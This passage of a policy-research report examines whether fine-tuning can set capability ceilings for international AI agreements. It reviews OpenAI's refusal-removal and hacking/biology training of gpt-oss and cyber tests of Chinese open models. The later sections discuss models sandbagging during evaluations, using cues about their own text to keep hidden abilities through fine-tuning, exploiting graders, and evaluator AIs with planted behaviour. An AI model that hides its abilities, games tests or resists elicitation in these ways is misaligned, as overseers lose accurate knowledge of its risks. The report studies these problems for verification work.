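The main experiments used reinforcement learning, with the same training system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model's score on a general science exam stayed about the same.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to answer questions using a web browser, because browsing had substantially raised the scores of its earlier models. In early trials, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. So the team used o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights are not public, to insert mistakes into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

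For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, college and unclassified levels. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites containing solutions. OpenAI used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. OpenAI also tested the model on five simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps into a complete intrusion.

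### What the training added in biology

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with human experts, with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned model against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers on making biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference from any of the three |
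| Multiple choice on hands-on knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The two protocol tests are the best evidence that the model lacked something important, because it scored below the experts on both even after training on data aimed at this weakness. The human scores on the first test came from nineteen scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. For the second, scientists wrote out procedures they had used that were not available online, then described what would go wrong if someone made a particular mistake.

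The model gained most on the written answers, where the released version had scored zero because it refused every question. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding browsing. An evaluator who tested only the released model would have badly underestimated it on this test, because the low score had little to do with missing knowledge.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also examined the model by hand and judged it less reliable than o3, with shallower answers.

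The team also tried majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common response counts as its final answer. This did not raise scores on hands-on knowledge or troubleshooting.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had been trained on the full datasets. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding biology text. But they also concede that putting the filtered documents back could improve the model further, which OpenAI did not test even though it had the documents.

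### What the training added in hacking

Training improved the model's hacking much less. On professional challenges, the team counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. Training raised the score by less than the margin of error, and the trained model was still three percentage points below o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

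Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that had helped most in biology, were of little use here. The original model never refused these tasks. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, guessing at answers and giving up on promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with security.

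The team then tried methods other than reinforcement learning. It ran supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3, both as written and after gpt-oss had reworded them to be closer to its own style. Neither version helped. In another experiment, the model proposed several next actions at each step and chose the best one. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

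The failed supervised training is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was trained on solutions to high-school and unclassified challenges but tested on professional-level ones. By Redwood Research's rule about demonstrations, failure after training on such easy solutions cannot show that the model is incapable of the harder challenges.

Allowing more attempts did help. To estimate how much, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

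share solved after k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α, which is 1 if the attempts are independent, falls as they become more alike. A model with p of 10% and fully independent attempts would need 14 of them to reach 75%. If α were 0.5, because the model kept making the same mistakes, it would need 174.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on professional challenges, extrapolating well beyond the number of attempts they had measured. They think so many tries would discourage an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system, but they accept that a well-resourced group could make them in private, for example when searching published code for vulnerabilities. A state's security service could do this. A limit on hacking ability therefore needs to specify the number of attempts, since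 the same model can be under the limit with 12 tries and over it with 400.

### How far the result supports a ceiling

Few evaluators could make as strong an attempt as OpenAI did. It had a training system built for this kind of model, data that specialists had helped to write, and stronger models that could generate more data. The model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, so there may have been little hidden ability left to recover. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues expected the extra training to bring targeted improvements but not to change general ability dramatically. The hacking scores stayed flat, which fits that expectation and is reasonable evidence about the model as it was then.

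The results are weaker evidence about what an owner could do next. The model failed mostly because it managed its time and tools badly, and a developer can improve those skills with more general training. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker trained the model on hacking challenges, but a state could fix the general weaknesses first and then train it on hacking.

Outside reviewers made the attempt stronger. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. Some changes were substantial; for example, OpenAI added its collection of deliberately faulty protocols after METR recommended training data closer to the protocol test. Without outside advice, even a leading developer might have reported a ceiling based on a less thorough attempt. However, OpenAI limited METR to suggestions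 that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, which ruled out a long programme of data collection.

Wallace and colleagues list further reasons why they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was fairly limited and had gaps, and the hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools around the model were simple, and other researchers have improved results by dividing an attack among several cooperating agents.

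In its model card, OpenAI describes the biology tests as a search for the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but warns that the hacking scores are probably lower bounds, because better software or elicitation could raise them substantially. The same warning applies to the biology tests, because nobody could show that the team had tried the best method there either.

The comparisons with other models also need care, because OpenAI gave only gpt-oss extra training for them. It therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the three Chinese models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. That error is a cautious one when the question is whether a release adds to the danger. The experiment also showed that fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly fell short of o3 without further training in biology or hacking, but not how capable o3 would have been with it. An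 evaluator who uses an already approved model as a yardstick should train both models in the same way.

Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues argue that a good score would not prove that a model had reached High, but that a poor one strongly suggests it lacks skills it would need to attack on its own. That inference is fair for a model that fails everything, but a score of zero doesn't show how far the model is from succeeding, because a model that completes nine of the ten steps in an intrusion scores the same as one that completes none.

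OpenAI wanted to publish the model, and a low score helped to justify doing so. METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version, though it says that its conclusions did not change.

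Publishing the weights puts some pressure on OpenAI to be accurate, since anyone who fine-tunes gpt-oss to a much higher score than OpenAI reported can embarrass the company. A state that keeps its weights secret and gives an inspector its own estimate of the model's maximum capability doesn't face that risk.

### What an inspector could reproduce

Because the weights of gpt-oss are public, a foreign inspector could attempt the same fine-tuning without OpenAI's help. Some of what OpenAI used is also available to anyone.

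| Ingredient | Available outside OpenAI | Internal to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The released weights | The near-final version used in the paper, and the fine-tuned versions |
| Removing refusals | Published methods that work on other open models | OpenAI's own data for this step |
| Biology data | Four public collections of questions | Questions on hands-on knowledge written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and chemistry questions |
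| Browsing | Ordinary web browsing tools | Training data from OpenAI's Deep Research product |
| Hacking data | Public competition challenges and security tools | Solutions by the forerunner of o3 |
| Training system | Other developers' reinforcement learning software | The system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models |
| Pre-training data | None | The documents that OpenAI filtered out |

An inspector could also have paid to use o3 and used it to insert mistakes into protocols, as OpenAI did. The training system would be harder to replace, because its value lies largely in settings and experience that OpenAI does not publish. Wallace and colleagues describe their method only in general terms, partly to avoid instructing attackers. They also note that building some of the datasets takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

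An inspector could still use the exercise as practice. If the inspector's best fine-tuned version of gpt-oss scored well below OpenAI's on the same tests, the difference would give a rough idea of how much the inspector was likely to miss on a model whose owner did not publish such a score. The inspector would need access to the tests, several of which OpenAI built itself.

### Newer models and the 2025 baselines

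OpenAI tried the method on o4-mini before using it on gpt-oss, and gave METR transcripts from those tests. It does not appear to have published a comparable exercise on a newer model. OpenAI announced several products and models between September 22 and November 4, 2026, but presented none of them as an open successor to gpt-oss.

Another developer, Thinking Machines, has repeated part of this work. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes fine-tuning Inkling, an open model released that summer, to measure its worst-case abilities. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives the model's size as about one trillion parameters, more than eight times that of gpt-oss-120b. Thinking Machines trained away the model's refusals and found no danger from weapons-related knowledge or hacking beyond what other open models already posed. The paper describes no further training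 to make Inkling better at biology or hacking, so the study is closer to the first stage of OpenAI's experiment than to the full experiment.

Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open models of its time, so the result does not show whether it ranks above or below o3. Wallace and colleagues had warned against relying on such comparisons alone. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none may stand out even as the series reaches a high level of danger. An agreement with a fixed limit avoids this problem if inspectors measure each model against that limit.

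The best closed models are now far more capable than the 2025 baseline. OpenAI rated o3 below High for cybersecurity, and in 2025 no model could complete a simulated intrusion unaided. Thirteen months after the release of gpt-oss, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that a new model, Astra, had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

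This also affects the estimate for gpt-oss, although its weights have not changed. In 2025 the team took its hacking demonstrations from a forerunner of o3. A developer repeating the experiment now could use a model that is far better at hacking, and could include solutions to professional-level challenges. It is unknown whether gpt-oss could learn much from them, but the 2025 experiment does not rule it out. An evaluator who relies on such an upper bound would have to repeat the test whenever the model's owner gained a much stronger model to teach with.

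## Whether an inspector can match the owning state

No international agreement yet gives one state the right to fine-tune another's model. The closest existing practice is government institutes' testing of Chinese models, most of which have published weights. Testers who have the weights can fine-tune them without permission, but official testers have published little evidence that they have done so.

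### Government tests of Chinese models

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Within a week of the release, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published joint tests of the model's hacking ability. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5.

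Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best US models. When a limit is on what a model is able to do, that single success matters more than the average. If an agreement banned models that can take over a small, weakly defended network once they have a way in, the ban would have covered Kimi K3. The result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could take over a well-defended network, because the test network, The Last Ones, has no active defenders and its designers planted a route through it.

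The two institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on one set of 41 tasks, which involve exploiting known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code. The model never got as far as running code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading US models did so on about 20 tasks. Because the institutes ran so few tests, this estimate has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

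According to TechInformed, a technology news site, Moonshot published the weights under its own licence after the joint test. The security company Irregular then tested a copy on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was the first with published weights to solve a challenge in the company's suite of multi-stage attacks. The model made progress on a harder suite, which involves finding unknown flaws in real targets, but produced no confirmed result.

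UK AISI had tested two other Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and ran both models on The Last Ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reported that the two models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. It thinks it probably underestimated them slightly, because it made no specific effort to elicit their capabilities. It planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way.

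"Slightly" is a judgement, since nobody has measured the difference. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss much better at hacking and failed, which gives this judgement some support, though GLM-5.2 might gain more from demonstrations by today's stronger models.

An inspector and a developer can also reach different estimates of the same model's ability. In April 2026, CAISI ran the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips, using the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published exam scores. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about two months behind the leading US models, while CAISI, using tests it had chosen in advance, put the gap at about eight months.

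Like most developers, DeepSeek had a commercial reason to make its model look strong. Under an agreement that set a ceiling on capability, a developer near the limit would have a reason to make its model look weak. It could recommend settings that weaken the model and publish the low scores they produce. An inspector who reproduced one of those scores would wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

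None of these four reports describes any fine-tuning, so their scores are lower bounds. That is enough for the institutes' purpose, which was to warn defenders about models that anyone could soon download. An inspector checking compliance with a limit would need to do much more.

### What each task requires

How much more depends on whether the inspector wants to recover a hidden ability or to bound what the owner could teach the model. Experiments with locked, filtered and open models give rough figures for both.

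| Resource | To recover a hidden ability | To bound what the owner could teach |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Between one and a few hundred correct solutions | Solutions as good as the best the owner could produce |
| Computing | About an hour on one chip for a small model | About ten chip-hours for the attack on a small filtered model, and a seven-figure sum in dollars for OpenAI's hypothetical attacker |
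| Tasks for reinforcement learning | None if the demonstrations are good, otherwise about a thousand | 264 hacking challenges in OpenAI's experiment, and as many as a state can build |
| Specialist knowledge | Enough to write or recognise a correct answer | Everything the owner's laboratories and security services know |
| Knowledge of the model's training | Helpful, especially for choosing demonstrations | The filtered documents, training settings and any safeguards against fine-tuning |
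| Time | Days | As long as the agreement lasts |

A small team has the resources for nearly everything in the middle column. In the UK institute's blind test, a single demonstration of the right task restored full performance, and providing one does not take a national programme. The hardened locks show that this won't always work, but where it does, the effort required depends almost entirely on how hard it is to find a correct example.

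The right-hand column has no natural limit. An inspector who wants to know what China or the United States could do with a model within a year has to estimate what one of the world's largest AI industries could achieve in that time. Even a single company can mount a large effort. Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model specialised for cybersecurity, built with several systems for generating training data, further pre-training on security material, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. An inspector who trained a general model on a few hundred solved challenges would be doing only a small part of that work.

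### Who can write the demonstrations

An inspector with a stronger model than the one under inspection can generate demonstrations cheaply. At present, American inspectors have that advantage over Chinese developers, and British inspectors have it too when American companies give them access. In October 2026 the best model with published weights was GLM-5.3. Barry calculated for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that its hacking scores matched those of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

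The newest American models could supply demonstrations much more skilled than anything Kimi K3 did in July. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route through it. With their safeguards against hacking turned off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Successful runs on networks like this would make good demonstrations for testing a weaker model. The inspector would need OpenAI's permission to train on them, and would have to hold back other networks for the final test.

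A Chinese inspector examining GPT-6.2 Astra would be in a much worse position. If the inspector's best model is weaker than Astra at hacking, supervised fine-tuning on its solutions could establish a ceiling only at the weaker model's level, which Astra already exceeds. The side with the stronger models could therefore check compliance far more convincingly than the other side could. A state that is behind might reasonably refuse to sign on those terms.

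An international body, or a country with no leading developer, can at least use GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, as a second-best teacher model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete working exploits without human help. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, so refusals would rarely stop an inspector from collecting hacking demonstrations. But the demonstrations would still fall short of the level needed to test the best closed models.

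The model under inspection can sometimes supply its own training examples. Kimi K3's one complete attack on The Last Ones is a correct demonstration in the model's own style. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run on that network costs $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, a hundred runs would cost $4,600, and a model that succeeds one time in ten would produce about ten complete attacks. Training on these might make the model succeed more reliably. But training on a model's own successes can't show what it is able to do if it holds back and so never succeeds, or if it never tries the best method.

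Human experts are the remaining source of demonstrations, and they are slow. If each demonstration took 20 hours, as The Last Ones does for a human expert, 200 would take 4,000 hours, or about two years for one person. One or two demonstrations might be enough to undo an ordinary lock, but a large set would occupy a whole team. The experts would also have to record each command and the reasoning behind it in a form the model could learn from.

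The problem is worse in fields where models already outperform the available experts. If the limit is an ability to find flaws that no human team has found, no human can demonstrate it, so the inspector would have to score the model's own attempts. A program can score an exploit, but scoring a plan to make a pathogen is much harder because the only conclusive check is an experiment that no inspector should run.

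### Computing, tasks and expertise

Computing is the resource in which an inspector can most easily match a modest effort by the owner. Irregular gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes for each weight, the weights alone fill 5.6 terabytes, the memory of about 40 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Ordinary fine-tuning also has to store the calculated adjustments and their running averages, which brings the total to around 16 bytes per weight:

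2.8 trillion × 16 bytes ≈ 45 terabytes, or the memory of about 320 chips

The training text needs additional memory. At $2 per chip-hour, a week on 320 chips would cost about $108,000. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far fewer chips. A government could therefore afford to fine-tune a model of this size, but an inspectorate would need engineers who can run training on hundreds of chips at once, and few people outside the large developers have done that.

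Good tasks for reinforcement learning are scarcer. UK AISI's full set of short hacking tasks has 96 items, little more than a third of the number OpenAI used to train gpt-oss. An inspector who trains a model on the official test can no longer use that test to measure it. Building new tasks takes specialists, and the institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber security, when it designed its harder networks. A state that owns a model can also have its intelligence agencies build such tasks, and it won't tell the inspector how many they have made.

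Weapons knowledge raises a difficulty that more money can't solve. A government inspector might know from classified work which steps in making a weapon are hard, and could write excellent demonstrations of them, but if the training takes place on the owner's machines, the owner could read them. The fine-tuned copy would also contain some of the knowledge, so both sides would want to see it destroyed. An international team would be even more restricted, since its members come from states that don't share such secrets. The owner can use whatever its own weapons laboratories know without showing it to anyone.

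The owner also knows how it trained the model. In October 2026, Moonshot announced a successor to Kimi K3 that has less hacking ability. ChinaTechNews reports in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) that the company removed hacking-related material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

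If Moonshot kept what it removed, it could put the material back in a later round of training. An outside tester would have to guess what was missing and then build a substitute.

The law may also bar an owner from handing over such material. According to the same report, draft Chinese export controls would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Any agreement that required the owner to share its hacking tasks would need an exception to such rules.

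### Improvements after the inspection

Even if both sides have the same staff and chips, the owner has an advantage over time because it can use methods that nobody had invented when the inspector left. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews the methods that developers had used to improve finished models, including fine-tuning a model to use tools, better prompts, software that lets a model work in several steps, and choosing the best of many answers.

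To compare such different methods, they converted each gain into the extra training that would have achieved the same result. If a model trained with computing C and then improved by some method does as well as an unimproved model trained with C′, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For most of the methods reviewed, matching the improvement on the relevant benchmark through more training alone would have taken more than 5 times the original compute, and for some it would have taken more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For a model that cost $4 million to train, a method equivalent to 5 times the compute would match the benchmark performance of a $20 million training run for less than $40,000.

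Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains from published results and ran no experiments. The gains also apply to particular tasks, so one can't multiply the figures for several methods to get a model's improvement on every task. Even so, past improvements make it unsafe to assume that this year's best elicitation will still be the best next year.

Recent Chinese models have improved quickly too. GLM-5.2 was the strongest published model for hacking in June 2026, and CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 by 17 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, also tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to the 日本時事新聞 news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). If Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on new pre-training, the jump is weak evidence of what anyone could have done with GLM-5.2's weights. But an agreement that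 covered all of a state's models would have needed a new inspection within about three months.

It also looks like the owners of these models could improve what still limits them. UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. Irregular thinks the remaining gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models is less in security knowledge than in reliability over long operations. OpenAI saw much the same with gpt-oss. A developer that makes its model better at long programming projects for commercial reasons might therefore also make it better at intrusion.

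### Giving an inspector access to the weights

An inspector can download a model's weights if they are published. But the strongest models are closed, and their weights are among the most valuable secrets a company or state has. An inspector can't fine-tune these models without an arrangement that protects the weights from theft and keeps the inspector's methods hidden from the owner.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide evaluating another country's model into three parts. The inspector must test the right model, both sides must be able to keep their secrets, and the evaluation must be effective. Most proposals for closing the gap between the inspector and the owning state deal with the first two.

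One option is a data centre that both sides trust. The owner would bring the weights, the inspector would bring demonstrations and tests, and guards from both sides would control what leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", since each side must be confident that the other has not hidden a way to extract information. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that building small trusted clusters to check what other chips have been doing is still an unsolved problem. A cluster for fine-tuning might have to be larger than one built only for such checks, because fine-tuning a model like Kimi K3 in full would take hundreds of chips.

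Secure hardware could reduce the need for a special building. Some Nvidia chips already support a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the system that could run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data hidden from the other. The inspector could also compare the weights in it with those in use elsewhere to confirm that the owner had not submitted a substitute model. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state, and Baker and colleagues add that the states may not trust the chips' suppliers.

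Such a system is also awkward for fine-tuning. Good elicitation involves looking at failures, changing the training and trying again, often many times. If each new piece of code needs the owner's approval, the owner can follow the inspector's reasoning and slow the work down. The two sides could instead approve a flexible training program in advance and let the inspector change only the data and settings. The owner would then have to accept data it can't read and trust that the results couldn't leak the model's weights.

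An automated evaluator might solve part of this problem. Both sides would examine an AI system and agree to trust it, then give it the model's weights, the secret demonstrations and the time it needed. It would fine-tune the model and report only whether the score exceeded the limit. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI system could check complex properties without revealing anything else, but that this depends on the technology developing favourably.

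The evaluator would have to be excellent at fine-tuning, and neither side could easily tell whether it was. It could also have hidden behaviour of its own, which is the problem the inspection was meant to solve. For example, an owner that helped build it might have trained it to do poor work on certain models. The states could test it on locked models with a known hidden ability, but success on those would not prove it would succeed on a model locked by an expert adversary.

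The most thorough attempt would use the owner's own training tools and engineers, with the inspector watching. The inspection would then have the owner's settings, software and experience, as OpenAI had its own when it trained gpt-oss. But the engineers would have a reason to make the training fail. They could choose a poor learning rate or weak data, or restore a lock after training, and the inspector might not notice.

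The inspector could test the owner's effort by including a locked model, which performs well only when given a password. Suppose the inspector prepares several altered copies of a published model, one of which scores 20% without its password and 60% with it, and asks the owner's team to get the highest score it can from each. If the team reaches only 25% on the locked copy, its failure on the model under inspection is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. If it reaches 60%, the team and its tools can recover at least that kind of hidden ability. The team could still work less hard on the model under inspection, so the owner must not be able to tell which models are the test.

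People may be easier to check than training runs. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These three need comparatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until research advances. An engineer could tell an inspector that the laboratory's own version of the model scores 80%, which might be more useful than a month of fine-tuning by outsiders. Whether anyone would say so depends on how many people know, how loyal they are and how well the agreement protects them.

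Baker and colleagues concentrate on overseeing large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips over several months. Monitoring chips at that scale could detect the training of a large new model, but an owner could add a forbidden ability to an existing model with much less computing. A thousand chips running for two months use about 1.5 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a $1 million fine-tuning run uses a third of that, and the 300-million-token attack on a filtered model took about ten chip-hours.

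### How much elicitation an agreement could require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets a standard for how thoroughly evaluators should elicit a model's capabilities when assessing the most serious risks. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories undertake to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, including through sandbagging. The code lists fine-tuning as one method. Signatories also undertake to match the elicitation that relevant misusers could achieve, and the tools and software with which people are likely to use the model.

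This works fairly well for a company that worries about criminals, because the company knows its own model better than almost any criminal would and can plausibly meet the standard. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss followed the same logic.

The same rule is nearly impossible to satisfy in an arms-control inspection, because the inspector must match the elicitation of the owning state, which has better data, knows the model better and has more time. "State of the art" is no easier to judge. The owner may keep the most advanced methods secret, so an inspector who used every published technique could still be a year behind the people who built the model.

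Scher and Thiergart are pessimistic about the third part of their problem, making the evaluation effective. They warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, even with secure hardware and the right model, because the science of evaluation is still at an early stage. For sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that the elicitation was sufficient. Baker and colleagues make a related point about rules that cap a model's test score. States could verify that a model scores below the cap and still need a separate argument that such models are safe enough.

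Negotiators could fix the inspector's effort in the agreement. They might allow 500 demonstrations, 50,000 chip-hours and 30 days for fine-tuning, and count the model as compliant if it stays below the capability limit. Both sides could then say in advance what the inspector must do, and a lagging state would not have to match a leading one. But they could not claim to know the most that the owner could get the model to do.

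If the procedure is fixed, the owner could also train the model to withstand it, for example by making the model resist exactly 50,000 chip-hours of ordinary fine-tuning. Some developers of tamper-resistant safeguards already try to make models resist fine-tuning. The inspector would need to keep the choice of demonstrations and training settings secret until the inspection began, and the parties would have to revise the budget as methods improved. The parties could also set the limit well below the ability they fear. That margin would have to allow for the owner's advantages in data, expertise and time, and nobody has measured how much difference those advantages make on a leading model.

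## What a failed fine-tuning attempt establishes

Suppose a model scores 20% on a set of network-intrusion tasks, and the agreed limit is 50%. An inspector fine-tunes the model five times, and the best run scores 22%. The inspector can report that these five runs, with these demonstrations, settings and budget, did not raise the score on this test above 22%. Any claim about what the model cannot do needs further assumptions.

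Even the 22% is uncertain, because the inspector tested only a sample of tasks. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 31%.

The evaluator also has to report how they trained and tested the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about one test set-up. It cites work by METR in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than changing the model version.

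Even a long list of failed fine-tuning attacks shows only that the model withstood those particular attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the paper that introduced the TAR safeguard, describes 26 fine-tuning attacks on its biology model, most of them 500 steps long. The developers varied the data, the learning rate and the training method, and most of the attacks failed. They warned that TAR's resistance varied with some learning rates and with methods that train only a few added weights. Rosati's team later broke a TAR model at four of the five learning rates it tried.

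### The premises behind an upper bound

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer lists the other conditions that must be met. A model that would hold back in the test must also hold back on the training tasks. Holding back on those tasks must make the demonstrations harder to fit or earn the model lower scores. Training must remove the behaviour it penalises thoroughly enough that the model stops holding back in the test too. If all these conditions are met, a model that still scores 22% after training probably can't do much better with its present weights.

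Even if a failed fine-tuning attempt establishes an upper limit on how well a model performs on practice intrusions, that limit applies to real intrusions only if the practice tasks are similar enough to them.

Using a failed attempt to bound what the owner could turn the model into also requires assuming that the inspector's effort at least matched the owner's. That assumption is usually false when the owner is a state with more data, time and expertise. The owner can also use methods other than fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists steering, editing, pruning, merging and distillation (training one model on another's output) among the ways to get around the safeguards in an open model's weights. A failed fine-tuning attempt is therefore mainly evidence about the model as it stands.

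### Holding back in the test but not in training

Clymer imagines a developer who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. One of the ten is secretly colluding with another AI system, and the model holds back only on that one. That task has an even chance of landing in the test half. If it does, the training never targets the holding back, and the model's failure at collusion does not show whether it can collude.

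This problem becomes less likely as the number of tasks grows. With 1,000 tasks, twenty of them about collusion, the chance that all twenty land in the test half is under one in a million. But an inspector may have only a few dozen realistic intrusion tasks, and the owner may have locked just one kind. The UK institute's evaluators missed Oak in this way, by training it on tasks where it was not underperforming. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that training on a subject the lock had never covered was not very effective at unlocking the subjects it did cover.

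An inspector can reduce this risk by including every kind of task in both the training and test halves. But testers sometimes keep the halves different on purpose, so that training does not teach the skill they want to measure. Clymer gives the example of misbehaving only when a prompt mentions the year 2024, which even GPT-2 could probably learn to do. An inspector therefore has reason to make the halves similar when seeking a firm upper limit on what the model can do, but to keep them different when worried about making a false accusation.

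Written demonstrations create another difference between training and test. In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the preceding part of an answer someone else wrote, whereas in the test it continues its own answer. A model that could tell the two apart might predict the demonstrations well but still hold back when continuing its own text. Roger had raised this possibility, and Clymer concludes that a model might easily keep holding back in this way after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

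Models can respond differently to their own writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token as they read various texts. Models that had been trained further after pre-training were three to four times less uncertain when reading their own answers. This difference was essentially absent at about two billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. A model that had only been pre-trained did not show it.

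In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could say, when asked, that someone else had written part of their answer. They inserted words that contradicted the model's usual preferences, for instance between independent and big-budget games. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, noticed 9% to 35% of the time, depending on where the words went, and never wrongly disowned its own text. With the most helpful prompting, it noticed 95% of the changes to its reasoning. It did well on longer records of software work but little better than chance on chat logs. Some of its apparent skill came from stray formatting tags the testing software had left in the text.

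These experiments show that models can detect the necessary cue, but not that any model has used it to keep an ability hidden through fine-tuning. The cue may weaken during training, since each step makes the model's own writing more like the demonstrated text.

Clymer describes several precautions. Testers can build demonstrations by replacing irregular stretches of the model's own answers with human writing, so that the model can't predict who wrote the next token. They can also compare how well the model predicts good answers with how well it writes them. If our inspector keeps some demonstrations out of training and the model gets much better at predicting them, but its intrusions don't improve, the inspector has reason to suspect that the model is holding back and shouldn't take the failure as evidence of low ability. Reinforcement learning avoids the difference between human and model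 writing because the model trains on its own attempts, but a model can resist it by never trying its best strategies.

### Whether training penalises holding back

Training can penalise poor work only if the demonstrations or the graders set a higher standard. If graders can't tell a model's best answer from a mediocre one, training won't penalise the model for giving the mediocre one. Worse, training may teach the model to exploit the graders' mistakes.

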